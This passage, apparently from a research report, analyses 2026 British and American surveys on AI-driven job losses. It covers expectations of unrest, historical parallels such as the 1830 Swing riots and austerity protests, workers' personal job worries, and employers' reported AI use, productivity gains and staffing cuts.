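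The Independent's headline also changes the finding by using the word "fears", because people can expect unrest without fearing it. A student who chose the first statement, for example, may think protest would be justified. Opinium did not ask whether people would welcome unrest, excuse it or join in, so the 34% figure for students does not show that a third of them are ready to take part.

### Other polls

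Only King's seems to have asked the public directly whether AI job losses will cause unrest. American polls have covered the worry and opposition that might lead to unrest.

Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans feared AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, while 37% did not worry about this at all. Levels of worry were fairly similar across age, sex and education groups. In Britain, students and the public are also about equally worried about the economic impact of AI job losses (68% and 69%), so greater worry about jobs does not seem to explain why students are more likely to predict unrest.

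The evidence on opposition is about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that 61% of US adult citizens opposed new ones in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Opposition was highest among people under 30, at 70%, compared with 57% among those aged 65 and over. Views of AI in general held steady over the same period, with 39% expecting it to affect the country negatively. If people had turned against data centres because they had turned against AI, those views should have worsened too, so the cause is more likely to be something about the buildings themselves.

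### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Labour-saving machines played a large part in an earlier wave of riots in England. In August 1830, unrest broke out among farm labourers in Kent and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. The riots are named after Captain Swing, the invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters.

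The machines threshed grain, separating it from the husks. Rural labourers had done this by hand through the winter, and it had provided up to half of their income for the season. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, poor harvests, poverty and news of revolutions in France and Belgium, but nobody had measured how much the machines contributed. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched almost 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots occurred in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the rest.

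That difference might have had another cause. A parish with many poor labourers, for example, could have been both a good place to sell a machine and a likely place for a riot. Farmers may also have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. To deal with both problems, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–1832, though they had been no calmer than others before then.

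This is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots, but the size of the effect is much less certain because the two estimates are so far apart. In the simple comparison, after adjusting for population and other differences, each extra machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more incidents. The estimate based on soil is 6.4 to 6.6, at least sixteen times as large. Part of the difference comes from missing records, which weaken the simple comparison. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements.

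Most of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine. Only about 5% of all parishes had one, so even with double the riot rate they made up roughly one in ten of those that rioted. Many of the others must have had machines that the records missed. But riots also spread by example, and Caprettini and Voth found more of them near Elham, the village where they began.

The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth think this is because labourers near the towns could leave for other work. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had kept cows and sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil method, and the researchers call them suggestive.

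The 1830 riots are in some ways a poor guide to AI. Farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and threshing machines eliminated most of their winter earnings. Few modern technologies have taken so much income from so many people at once, and Caprettini and Voth describe unrest caused by technological unemployment as rare so far. The machines also created no skilled jobs in place of the lost ones, since horses, women and boys could operate them. The labourers could not vote, so rioting was one of the few ways they could exert pressure.

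### Spending cuts and unrest

A more recent study, by Ponticelli and Voth, compared government budgets with unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008, counting incidents reported in the *New York Times*. The average country had about 1.5 incidents a year. The average was below 1.4 in years when government spending rose as a share of the economy, and moderate cuts made no difference. It was 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3% of national income, and about 4 when they were 5% or more.

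After adjusting for economic growth and for differences between countries and years, Ponticelli and Voth found that a cut of 2.5% of national income was associated with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people. For Britain, that is a cut of roughly £75 billion a year and about one extra incident. As in the Swing study, the estimate was much larger with a method designed to isolate cause and effect. Governments tend to copy their neighbours, so the researchers used neighbouring countries' earlier budgets to predict each country's cuts. This gave an estimate of 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, or about 12 in a country of Britain's size.

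Tax rises had no clear effect, and a shrinking economy had a smaller effect than spending cuts. In a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, raising spending cuts from 1% to 10% of national income increases the predicted number of incidents from about 0.1 to 0.7 a year. If cuts stay at 1% but the economy shrinks by 10%, the number rises only to about 0.3. The effect of cuts remained when the researchers also accounted for changes in unemployment, which they could do for the years after 1970.

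The study doesn't test whether unemployment causes unrest, so it can't show whether the 22% are right. But it does suggest that the government's response to AI job losses could matter as much as the losses themselves. If many office workers lost their jobs, the state would collect less income tax and pay more in benefits. The study links cuts to services with protest, which the government might avoid by borrowing or raising taxes instead.

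Ponticelli and Voth also checked whether unrest rises in the year before an economy worsens, as it might if people protested in anticipation. They found no sign of this, though they add that people may have forecast badly. Protests have, however, followed announcements of specific plans. French protests in 1995 were concentrated in the weeks after the prime minister, Alain Juppé, presented his austerity plan, and Italians protested in late 1994 against pension and benefit cuts planned for the following year. General gloom about AI, of the kind the King's survey measures, is therefore a weak warning sign of unrest, and a large employer's announcement that it will replace thousands of specific jobs would be a stronger one.

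### From job loss to disorder

Voth compares a riot to a forest fire in an interview published by the American Economic Association. He argues that somebody will always throw a match, and that the harder question is why the forest was dry. The evidence from 1830 and the budget study suggests that at least four things have to happen before job losses lead to disorder, and any of them might not happen.

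| Step | In England in 1830 | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people lose income in a short time | Machines took away winter threshing | Slow adoption, or new jobs that appear as quickly as old ones go |
| They have no good alternative | Labourers had lost common land, and many lived far from a factory town | Other work nearby, retraining, adequate benefits |
| They blame somebody they can reach | Local farmers owned the machines and kept the profits | Sharing the gains, or a chance to win change through unions and elections |
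| An incident starts the disorder and others copy it | A poor harvest and revolutions abroad, then the first riots in Kent | Quick concessions, accurate information, effective policing |

In Britain, AI has not yet clearly got past the first step. The best evidence of harm is a fall of a few per cent in junior hiring. The people affected were never hired, so they share no workplace or former employer and are harder to organise than farmhands who worked in the same barns.

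However, British graduates do have some things in common with people who protest. They are concentrated in cities, and densely populated parishes had more riots in 1830, even after allowing for other differences. Nearly all of them also carry a phone, and Ponticelli and Voth found that spending cuts led to more unrest in countries with more telephones per person, which they attribute to the ease of communicating.

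The second step is the strongest reason to take the 22% seriously. Labourers in 1830 could avoid the threshing machine by moving to a town where factories were hiring. An accounts clerk who loses a job to AI today can look for other office work, and with unemployment below 5% many would find it. But if AI took over most kinds of office work at about the same time, office workers would need to move into care work or the building trades, often for less pay or after years of training.

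The third step is harder to judge. A labourer in 1830 knew which farmer had bought the machine, but a graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications can't tell whether to blame AI, payroll taxes or a weak economy. The survey found that only 10% of the public blame AI most for the fall in junior vacancies. Opinion could change quickly if large companies began to attribute mass redundancies to AI.

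The events that trigger riots are almost impossible to predict. The English riots of August 2011 began after police shot and killed Mark Duggan in Tottenham, north London. The riots of summer 2024 followed the murder of three girls in Southport and false claims online about the killer. Neither was a protest about unemployment, though Ponticelli and Voth list the 2011 riots among cases in which unrest coincided with austerity. Disorder during a wave of AI redundancies could easily start with something unrelated, and people would argue for years about whether AI had caused it.

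The authorities' response affects what happens after the first incident. In 1830 the army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Yet political reform followed, and one study cited by Caprettini and Voth treats the riots as a cause of it. British workers can now vote, strike and sue, all of which are safer than arson. Ponticelli and Voth nevertheless found the link between spending cuts and unrest only in democracies, perhaps because citizens there have less reason to fear a crackdown. Their measure of unrest includes peaceful demonstrations and strikes, so the finding partly reflects people using those rights.

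### Protests and violence in 2026

People have begun to protest against AI, though seldom over jobs alone. On 21 March 2026, demonstrators calling for a pause in AI development rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and then marched to the office of xAI, a rival company, Reuters reported. Alongside the King's results, Desmarais mentions QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that grew rapidly after OpenAI agreed in February to let the US Department of War use its AI in military operations. The boycott is not evidence of unrest over job losses, because it spread in response to the military contract.

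Anger about jobs is more visible in the United States than it was a year ago. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, says public anger over AI-linked redundancies is spreading. Students booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, when he talked about AI in a graduation speech at the University of Arizona. According to The Lowdown Blog's *How Americans' Anti-AI Rebellion Is Becoming "Acute Crisis" Threatening Growth* (2026), which appears to reproduce a *Wall Street Journal* report, other speakers had the same reception, and the anger has influenced elections and led to isolated acts of violence.

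The violence has included petrol bombs thrown at the homes of chief executives and shots fired at the doors of city councillors, according to Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, a summary of the newspaper's reporting. The article attributes the wider hostility to fear of losing jobs, concern about children, and the cost and environmental impact of data centres. Without evidence of each attacker's motive, these incidents can't be counted as unrest caused by job losses. They are also crimes committed by a few people, whereas most respondents probably had mass disorder in mind.

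Data centres have attracted the most organised opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, found that local opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Entrepreneur. Another 20 were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, a record. The Lowdown Blog reports that consumers resent higher energy prices made worse by data centres, and Garekar found residents putting up signs against the centres in the suburbs of Philadelphia. Planning systems exist to handle this kind of opposition, and most of it seems to have stayed within the law so far.

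Beazley, a London insurer, had predicted physical protests against data centres in 2026. One of its executives told Insurance Times that people would object to the buildings' energy use and to job losses. Intelligent Insurer treats the King's finding as support for this forecast, but the survey had no question about data centres, and 22% of people expecting unrest is not evidence that it will happen. Insurers also have a commercial interest in businesses preparing for disruption.

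Beazley may still be right about where a protest over jobs would take place. Software that replaces a clerk leaves nothing in the office for protesters to surround or smash, unlike the threshing machines of 1830. They could gather at a data centre instead, and in many American towns people who lost their jobs to AI could join existing campaigns against them.

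## Most workers do not expect to lose their own job

Opinium asked the 1,215 workers how worried they were about "your own job being replaced by AI". Of these workers, 55% were not worried and 38% were, including 16% who were very worried.

| | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Not very worried | Not at all worried | Total worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 16% | 22% | 32% | 24% | 38% |
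| Graduates | 19% | 26% | 33% | 17% | 45% |
| Non-graduates | 14% | 20% | 30% | 31% | 34% |

About one in twenty of each group didn't know. (The two unworried answers for all workers add up to 56% rather than 55%, presumably because of rounding.)

The gap between graduates and non-graduates is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 6. "Graduate" here means anyone with a qualification at Level 4 or above, such as a higher national certificate. Graduates made up 62% of the workers in the two groups. Weighting reduced their influence, so the published share of workers who are worried is lower than the unweighted 41%.

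Most workers don't think AI can currently do their job. When Opinium asked how much of their daily work AI could already do to at least the same standard, 48% said very little or none and only 7% said most or all. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to say it could do at least some (49% against 33%), which fits with graduate work being more exposed to AI. They were also more likely to be excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting (41% against 28%), so they seem to expect AI both to do more of their work and to improve their jobs more.

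Only 17% of workers think AI can do half or more of their work, so at least 21% are worried even though they don't think it can do that much. They are presumably looking ahead, which is sensible because AI agents are improving quickly. Workers who feel safe because of what AI can't do today have less reason for confidence than they may realise.

### Three in ten expect to need a new career

Opinium asked workers how likely it was that they would need to "retrain for another career" because of AI in their lifetime, which is closer to asking for a forecast than asking about worry. Of those workers, 29% thought it likely, 52% thought it unlikely and 19% didn't know. The 29% may leave out some people who expect to be made redundant, because an accounts clerk who lost one job to AI and found another in accounts would not need a new career.

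Graduates were again more likely than non-graduates to expect disruption (36% against 24%). But similar shares of both groups thought retraining unlikely (51% and 54%), because more non-graduates were undecided.

| Age of workers | Likely to need retraining | Unlikely | Don't know | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–29 | 44% | 39% | 17% | 643 |
| 30–44 | 38% | 42% | 20% | 431 |
| 45–64 | 16% | 65% | 19% | 413 |
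| 65 and over | 5% | 89% | 6% | 66 |

The youngest group comes from the separate sample of young people. For workers aged 30 to 44, the slide's heading gives 36%, but the answers in the chart add up to 38%.

The phrase "in your lifetime" gives young workers far more time for something to happen, so the age gap does not show that they think AI is more dangerous. Suppose everybody faced a 2% chance each year of having to change career because of AI. A 22-year-old who planned to retire at 67 would have a 60% chance of having to do so before retiring, and a 55-year-old would have a 22% chance. The younger worker should answer "likely" and the older one "unlikely", even though they agree about the yearly risk.

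### How both worries can be reasonable

Among the same workers, 69% are worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, so at least 31% are worried about that but not about their own job. Simperl drew a similar contrast in her June slides, under the heading "And other jobs are at risk, not ours". She compared the 38% of workers who are worried about their own job with the 57% of the public who expect far more jobs to be lost than created. These figures are a poor match because the first measures workers' worry and the second measures the whole public's forecast.

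Workers can consistently worry about AI's effect on the economy and expect to keep their own jobs. Suppose everyone expects AI to eliminate the jobs of a quarter of Britain's payrolled employees, about 7.5 million people, and knows which jobs will go. A quarter of workers will expect to lose their job, and the rest will rightly expect to keep theirs. All of them could still worry about the economy, since mass redundancies would reduce tax revenue, take customers away from other businesses and increase competition for the remaining jobs. If they all did, the gap between the two worries would be 75 percentage points, more than twice the gap in the survey.

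The example works less well if nobody knows which jobs will go, because each worker would then have a one-in-four chance of redundancy. They could all correctly say that they would probably keep their job, but a risk that large would be worth worrying about. So if workers expect heavy losses, most of them can reasonably be calm only if they have some idea of who is at risk. The greater worry among graduates suggests that workers have at least a rough idea.

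A gap like this can exist even if every worker's prediction is correct. *The AI Workplace* (Berman, Daly and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 767 knowledge workers for the consultancy Irrational Labs, found that 8% believed AI would replace them, while 29% believed it would replace workers in other industries. The consultants called this "mathematically impossible", but the percentages count people who hold a belief, not jobs. If all 767 correctly predicted that AI would replace translators, and ten of them were translators, about 1% would expect to be replaced and 99% would expect it to happen in another industry.

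### Other surveys of personal job worry

Other British and American surveys have found that anywhere from a tenth to just over half of people are worried, partly because the surveys asked about different things. TechRadar's *Half of workers worry AI will still take their job* describes a British poll commissioned by the GMB union, and Jackson's *Over Half of UK Adults Worried About AI's Impact on Their Job* (2025) describes one commissioned by the Trades Union Congress (TUC). The main American sources are a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, and *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a large academic survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026).

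| Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK workers, for King's, April 2026 | Their own job "being replaced by AI" | 38% worried |
| UK workers, for the GMB | AI taking their job | 48% worried |
| UK adults, for the TUC, reported in August 2025 | The impact of AI and new technologies on their job | More than half concerned |
| US adults, for Reuters, June 2026 | AI putting them or someone in their household out of work | 53% worried |
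| US workers, for the Boston Fed, December 2025 | Agreement, from 1 to 5, that "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" | 10% chose 4 or 5 |
| US workers, for Hartley and colleagues, March 2026 | The probability of losing their job to generative AI within two years | 20% on average |

The TUC asked the broadest of the British questions, because someone who expected to keep their job but disliked how it was changing could answer "concerned".

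The Reuters/Ipsos figure of 53% includes worry about other people's jobs, so although it is much higher than the King's figure, it is not evidence that Americans feel less secure than the British. If 38% of workers were worried about their own job, and one partner's worry were unrelated to the other's, 62% of two-earner couples would include at least one worried person. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried, according to London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.

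The Boston Fed's 10% is low partly because it leaves out everyone who chose the middle of the scale. The share who were worried roughly doubled during 2025, from 5%. In the same survey, 60% of workers expected AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 65% expected this and only 3% were worried about their own job. As in Britain, this pattern makes sense because an industry can lay people off without threatening the jobs of most of its staff.

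For its tracker *How much Brits worry about the automation of their work*, YouGov asks British workers twice a year how worried they are that their type of work "could be automated" within their lifetime. A lorry driver of 60 might worry about that without expecting to lose his own job, so the results don't measure the same thing as the King's figure.

### The experiment on thinking

A second contrast in the King's survey is harder to explain. Opinium used a split sample, randomly dividing respondents into two groups and giving each a different version of a question. The groups should differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. Because nobody sees both versions, people can't adjust one answer to fit the other, but the results also can't show how many people hold both opinions.

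Half of the public sample answered a question about whether AI tools are making "people's ability to think for themselves" better or worse. The other half answered the same question about their own ability. The halves had 996 and 1,004 people.

| Effect of AI tools on | Better | No difference | Worse | Don't use AI tools | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ability to think for themselves | 11% | 16% | 60% | Not offered | 13% |
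| Their own ability to think for themselves | 15% | 30% | 27% | 18% | 10% |

The 33-point difference is far larger than the margin of error of about 4 points. But the versions differed in their answer options as well as in whose ability they covered. Only one let people say they don't use AI. Excluding those people, 33% say AI is making their own thinking worse, and the gap shrinks to 27 points.

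Only some people lose their jobs, so most workers can be right to think they will keep theirs. Harm to people's thinking would not obviously be limited to one group. If AI is making people in general think less well, most people who use it should be affected, yet only a third of them say they are. Some may not have noticed, since weakened judgement is hard to detect in oneself. Others may overestimate the harm to everyone else. The survey didn't test anybody's thinking, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

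The 60% may still be right. More people say AI has made their own thinking worse (27%) than better (15%), so someone asked about "people" could reasonably answer "worse" if they were thinking of the average effect.

Differences in use probably also explain some of the gap. Someone who uses ChatGPT once a month may be right that it hasn't affected them, and may be thinking of much heavier users when asked about "people". The gap is smaller among students, nearly all of whom use AI. Among female students, 59% say AI is making people worse at thinking for themselves and 46% say it is doing so to them. Among male students the figures are 36% and 28%, a difference that could be due to chance.

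### Research on optimism about oneself

Psychologists have studied such gaps since Neil Weinstein published *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On the whole, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. They could not all be right, because the students' chances as a group cannot be better than the group's average.

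Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn's 2011 critique of Weinstein's paper, also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias can produce the same pattern. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), by Harris, de Molière and colleagues, illustrates this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. If everybody knew their own future and rated their risk against the average person's on the usual scale, from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher), the 6% who will get cancer would choose +3. The other 94% might choose −1. Because the scale stops at +3, the 6% could not offset the rest, and the average would be 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76. A researcher would normally read that as optimism, although everyone had answered correctly.

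If this explanation is right, people should seem pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will not experience those either. Several earlier studies had found this pattern. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies designed to remove the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism.

Weinstein, James Shepperd and two others answered the 2011 critique in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argued that the critique applies mainly to comparisons between a group's average answer and the average person. It has less force when researchers compare an individual's prediction with an objective standard, such as what later happens to that person.

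The critique fits the King's finding on jobs well, because losing a job to AI is still rare and most workers are right to think their risk is below average. It doesn't explain why respondents who believe that AI is harming most people's thinking don't readily report harm to their own. When an event happens to most people, the same arithmetic makes unbiased people seem pessimistic about themselves, so these respondents should be quick to report harm.

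Other research looks for the error in what people believe about others. Harford (2026), in *It's the end of the world as we know it*, describes decade-old Ipsos MORI data on happiness in different countries. Canadians and Norwegians guessed highest, saying that 60% of their fellow citizens would call themselves at least rather happy. Even in Hungary, the least happy country, 69% did. A quirk of the scale can't explain the gap, because the researchers compared the guesses with what people said about themselves.

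The pattern is also old. Pew Research Center (1997) reported that in surveys going back to 1959, Americans had usually rated their own lives above the state of the country, and that by 1996 the gap in optimism about the future was the widest on record.

Ritchie suggests in *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart* that people are more optimistic about their own lives partly because they know them in detail and know much less about the wider world. Our World in Data describes another explanation, from the psychologist Martin Seligman, that people feel optimistic about what they can control. Both could apply to AI. A worker knows which parts of her job need a human and can decide how much to rely on a chatbot, but hears about other people's jobs and habits mostly from the news.

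### Whether workers are too calm

Research on AI and jobs has found the same tendency, though some of the evidence is weak. *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* found that people expected AI to affect other jobs more than their own, and that this bias was weaker among those who knew more about AI. But the study had only 201 participants, recruited through social media. Warnings seem to have little effect. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The earlier dates made people only slightly more worried about their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

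None of this proves that workers underestimate their own risk. The best test is to compare their predictions with what happens, and so far American workers look too pessimistic about AI. Hartley and colleagues found that workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. Yet there was no statistically significant fall in job adverts or rise in layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%, slightly below the actual rate of 16%.

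The 20% average also makes workers seem more worried than most of them are. Among workers who don't use AI in their job, 53% put the risk below 5%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. People may also overstate small risks when asked for a number from 0 to 100, because they have far more room to err upwards than downwards. The two years don't end until March 2028, so the pessimists may still prove right.

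Hartley and colleagues found more fear among people who use AI more. Among people in similar occupations and demographic groups, each extra ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. This may be because using AI teaches people what it can do, or because people in threatened jobs use it more. If the first explanation is correct, worry could grow in Britain as more people use AI at work. In the King's survey, 29% of workers never use it for their job.

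## What employers say, and how it differs from what the public says

Employers are far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on the number of jobs. Among employers, 49% think AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, compared with 17% of the public. Employers also view AI's current effects more favourably, although here Opinium asked them about their own organisation and the public about jobs in general.

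| Answer | Employers | The public | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 49% | 17% | Yes |
| New jobs and opportunities will make up for lost jobs | 66% | 28% | Yes |
| AI is likely to eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years | 59% | 56% | Yes |
| AI is mainly assisting workers so far | 56% | 24% | No |
| AI is mainly replacing workers so far | 12% | 32% | No |
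| AI will mainly be assisting workers in five years | 49% | 18% | No |
| AI will mainly be replacing workers in five years | 23% | 47% | No |

These figures come from the charts. The commentary beside one chart instead gives employers' present-day answers as 54% and 15%, and gives 23% for the public where the chart shows 18%.

### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Both groups chose between the same two statements about the number of jobs, so the wording can't explain the gap. Undecided respondents can't explain it either, because leaving them out slightly widens the gap, to 57% of employers and 23% of the public. Employers are about as likely as the public to expect heavy losses of junior office jobs. The main difference is that employers are more likely to expect other jobs to appear.

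The gap between employers and the public over whether AI mainly assists or replaces workers is harder to interpret. Suppose that 88 of every 100 firms use AI to help their staff and lose nobody, while the other 12 each replace 50 people. Only 12% of employers would report that AI was mainly replacing workers, but someone who knew all the facts could still say that its main effect on jobs in general was to replace people.

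US executives were more pessimistic than US employees about the effect of AI on jobs at their own firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked both groups how AI would change the number of people working for their firm over the next three years. Executives expected a fall of 1.2% on average and employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

There is a hint of the same thing in Britain. King's College London found that 45% of employers worry about AI replacing jobs in their organisation, while 38% of workers worry about their own job. The comparison is loose, since an employer can worry about a few posts while most staff are safe. Opinium didn't ask workers whether AI was mainly assisting or replacing people in their workplace, so we can't tell how much of the 32-point gap on "assisting" would remain if everyone had answered about the same thing.

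### Who answered for the employers

The employer sample leaves out the smallest firms and consists entirely of senior managers. These managers often choose the software, so they have some reason to think well of it, and they know about its effect on junior staff partly from what others tell them.

Some 88% of employers say they have a good understanding of how their employees use AI. But 42% of workers say their employer has given no clear guidance on whether to use it, and only 25% say their employer encourages it. *AI Adoption Research*, a government survey of 3,500 businesses, had a related problem. Researchers interviewed the person responsible for technology at each business, and acknowledged that this would not reveal AI use that management doesn't know about.

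Yotzov and colleagues raise the more basic worry that some respondents to paid online surveys of executives are not executives. They cite a study that put the share of impostors in such samples as high as 80%. King's College London has not explained how Opinium checked its respondents' positions, but there is no evidence of a problem on that scale. Even a modest share of impostors would distort the figure for an uncommon answer. If a fifth of respondents were impostors who answered "yes" or "no" at random, a true figure of 15% would appear as 22%.

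### Nearly all use AI, or about a third do

Only 8% of employers said their organisation was not using AI at all. The most common uses were data analysis (56%), research (41%) and administrative tasks such as note-taking (40%).

Official figures are far lower. The ONS found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Even among businesses with 250 or more employees, the figure was 49%. Surveys of managers usually give higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues put the UK figure at 71%, and CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook* (2026) put it at 83% among more than 2,000 employers in autumn 2026.

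According to ONS, the higher estimates reflect a senior manager's view of whether the firm uses AI anywhere, while the lower ones capture direct use by particular workers or business functions. A firm where one analyst tidies spreadsheets with a chatbot could count as a user on the first measure but not on the second. Most use also seems shallow. Only 10% of the businesses that told ONS they used AI said they used it extensively, and the CIPD found that 40% of employers were still using it in an ad hoc, experimental way.

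The King's sample probably contains too many firms that are enthusiastic about AI. But the 92% figure for AI use is less surprising than it looks, because it counts any use and covers the kind of firm that uses AI most.

### Productivity and being good at a job

Of the 460 employers using AI, 86% said it had improved productivity, and about half of those called the improvement significant. Of the 837 workers using AI, 33% said it made them better at their job, 47% said it made no difference and 11% said it made them worse at it. King's College London calls this a "stark contrast".

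The two questions measure different things. Opinium asked employers whether they had seen "any improvements in productivity", giving saving time, reducing costs and improving quality as examples. It asked workers whether AI made them better or worse at their job. If a clerk who used to spend two hours writing up the minutes of a meeting now spends one, her employer can truthfully report a gain. But if the minutes are no better than before, she may feel no better at her job, or feel that she is getting worse at it because the software does the part that took skill.

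Counting firms rather than people also inflates the contrast. If every firm had 100 staff who used AI, and it made ten of them much better at their jobs and changed nothing for the other 90, every employer could report an improvement but only 10% of workers would.

Employers gave more modest answers when the CIPD asked about job performance, which is closer to what Opinium asked workers. Among employers using AI, 62% reported better performance, with 52% saying it was only a little better and 10% a lot better. Employers were still more positive than the workers in the King's survey, but the gap was 29 points instead of 53.

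The gains almost disappear under a stricter measure. The UK data in the study by Yotzov and colleagues come from the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's monthly survey of about 2,500 senior executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of these executives said that AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. Some of their firms don't use AI, but if 71% do, at most about 15% of the executives at those firms can have noticed any effect, good or bad.

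Both results could be correct. Saving an hour on meeting minutes raises sales per employee only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people, and many firms have presumably done neither. The 86% figure shows that most managers can point to something AI has made quicker, cheaper or better, but it is weak evidence that their firms produce noticeably more with the same staff.

When Opinium asked employers for their main reasons for using AI, the most common answer was increasing productivity (62%). A different question asked what employees could do if AI took over their routine tasks. Learning new skills came first (46%), and creative thinking tied for second with more meaningful work (43% each). Simperl muddled these results in the release when she said employers see creative thinking as the top benefit AI can offer, ahead of productivity.

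### Where the gains went

Opinium asked the 396 employers who had seen improvements what they had done as a result. They could choose several answers.

| What the organisation did | Share of employers with gains |
|---|---|
| Invested in further AI or technology | 41% |
| Allowed staff to focus on higher-value work | 40% |
| Improved products or services | 37% |
| Reduced hours or improved flexibility for staff | 27% |
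| Reinvested in growth or new projects | 26% |
| Reduced prices for customers | 15% |
| Increased pay or bonuses | 14% |
| Returned value to shareholders or owners | 11% |
| Too early to say | 18% |

The economic case for new jobs depends heavily on firms cutting prices or expanding. 15% had cut prices and 26% had expanded, which is not negligible for a technology that most firms adopted recently, and competition may push more of them to cut prices later. But buying more technology was much more common than either, which fits the public's expectation that companies will spend the savings on more AI. The published list of answers does not include employing fewer people, which Opinium covered in a separate question.

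Pressure from above may help explain the spending. Investors, shareholders or senior leaders are encouraging 64% of employers to use AI, and discouraging only 9%. Encouragement is more common in firms with 250 or more staff (71%) than in small ones (51%). The respondents are senior managers themselves, so some may be describing encouragement from close colleagues.

### One in five have cut roles or hiring

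Opinium asked whether organisations had "made any roles redundant or reduced your hiring specifically because of artificial intelligence", and 101 of the 460 employers using AI (22%) said yes. King's College London's release describes this as "a fifth of all employers (22%)", but employers not using AI didn't answer the question. If none of them cut jobs because of AI, the share of the full sample of 506 is 20%, so "a fifth" is right either way.

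| Size of organisation | Employers using AI | Had cut roles or hiring | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (11–49 staff) | 88 | 9% | ±6 |
| Medium (50–249) | 194 | 24% | ±6 |
| Large (250–999) | 94 | 29% | ±9 |
| Corporate (1,000 or more) | 84 | 23% | ±9 |

The report's commentary describes the likelihood of cuts as rising sharply with an organisation's size. The gap between small and large organisations is 20 points, with a combined margin of error of about 11, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between large and corporate organisations is only 6 points, with a margin of about 13, so it could easily be due to chance. The results support a difference between small organisations and all larger ones, but not a steady rise with size.

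Even that step doesn't show that jobs in bigger firms are at more risk. A firm that left one vacancy unfilled counts the same as one that dismissed a thousand people, and bigger firms have more posts to cut. Suppose a firm with 25 staff has a 9% chance of losing at least one post to AI. If each post in a firm of 500 carried the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one cut there would be about 85%. Real decisions aren't independent, but by this reasoning surprisingly few of the larger firms had cut anything.

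The sample has too few small firms, which raises the overall figure. If small firms made up four-fifths of the sample instead of just over a fifth, and answered in the same way, the share of employers reporting cuts would fall from 20% to about 11%. That would be a better estimate of the share of firms making cuts, but not of the share of jobs, because large firms employ so many people.

Among the 101 employers who had made cuts, 33% said efficiency had improved with no significant downsides, and 32% said it had improved but with problems such as skills gaps or lower morale. Another 18% had seen little effect, and 12%, about a dozen respondents, said the cuts had created more problems than they solved.

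### Larger surveys find fewer cuts

Other British surveys find that an even larger majority of firms have not changed their staffing because of AI. The British Chambers of Commerce surveyed mostly small and medium-sized firms, and IT Brief UK reported the results.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's, April 2026 | Employers using AI | Any redundancy or reduced hiring because of AI | 22% |
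| ONS, June 2026 | Medium-sized businesses using AI | AI had reduced overall headcount | Just under 7% |
| British Chambers of Commerce, 2026 | Small and medium-sized firms using AI | No effect on workforce size in the past year | 95% |
| Decision Maker Panel, November 2025 to January 2026 | UK firms, including non-users | No effect on number of employees in the past three years | 89% |

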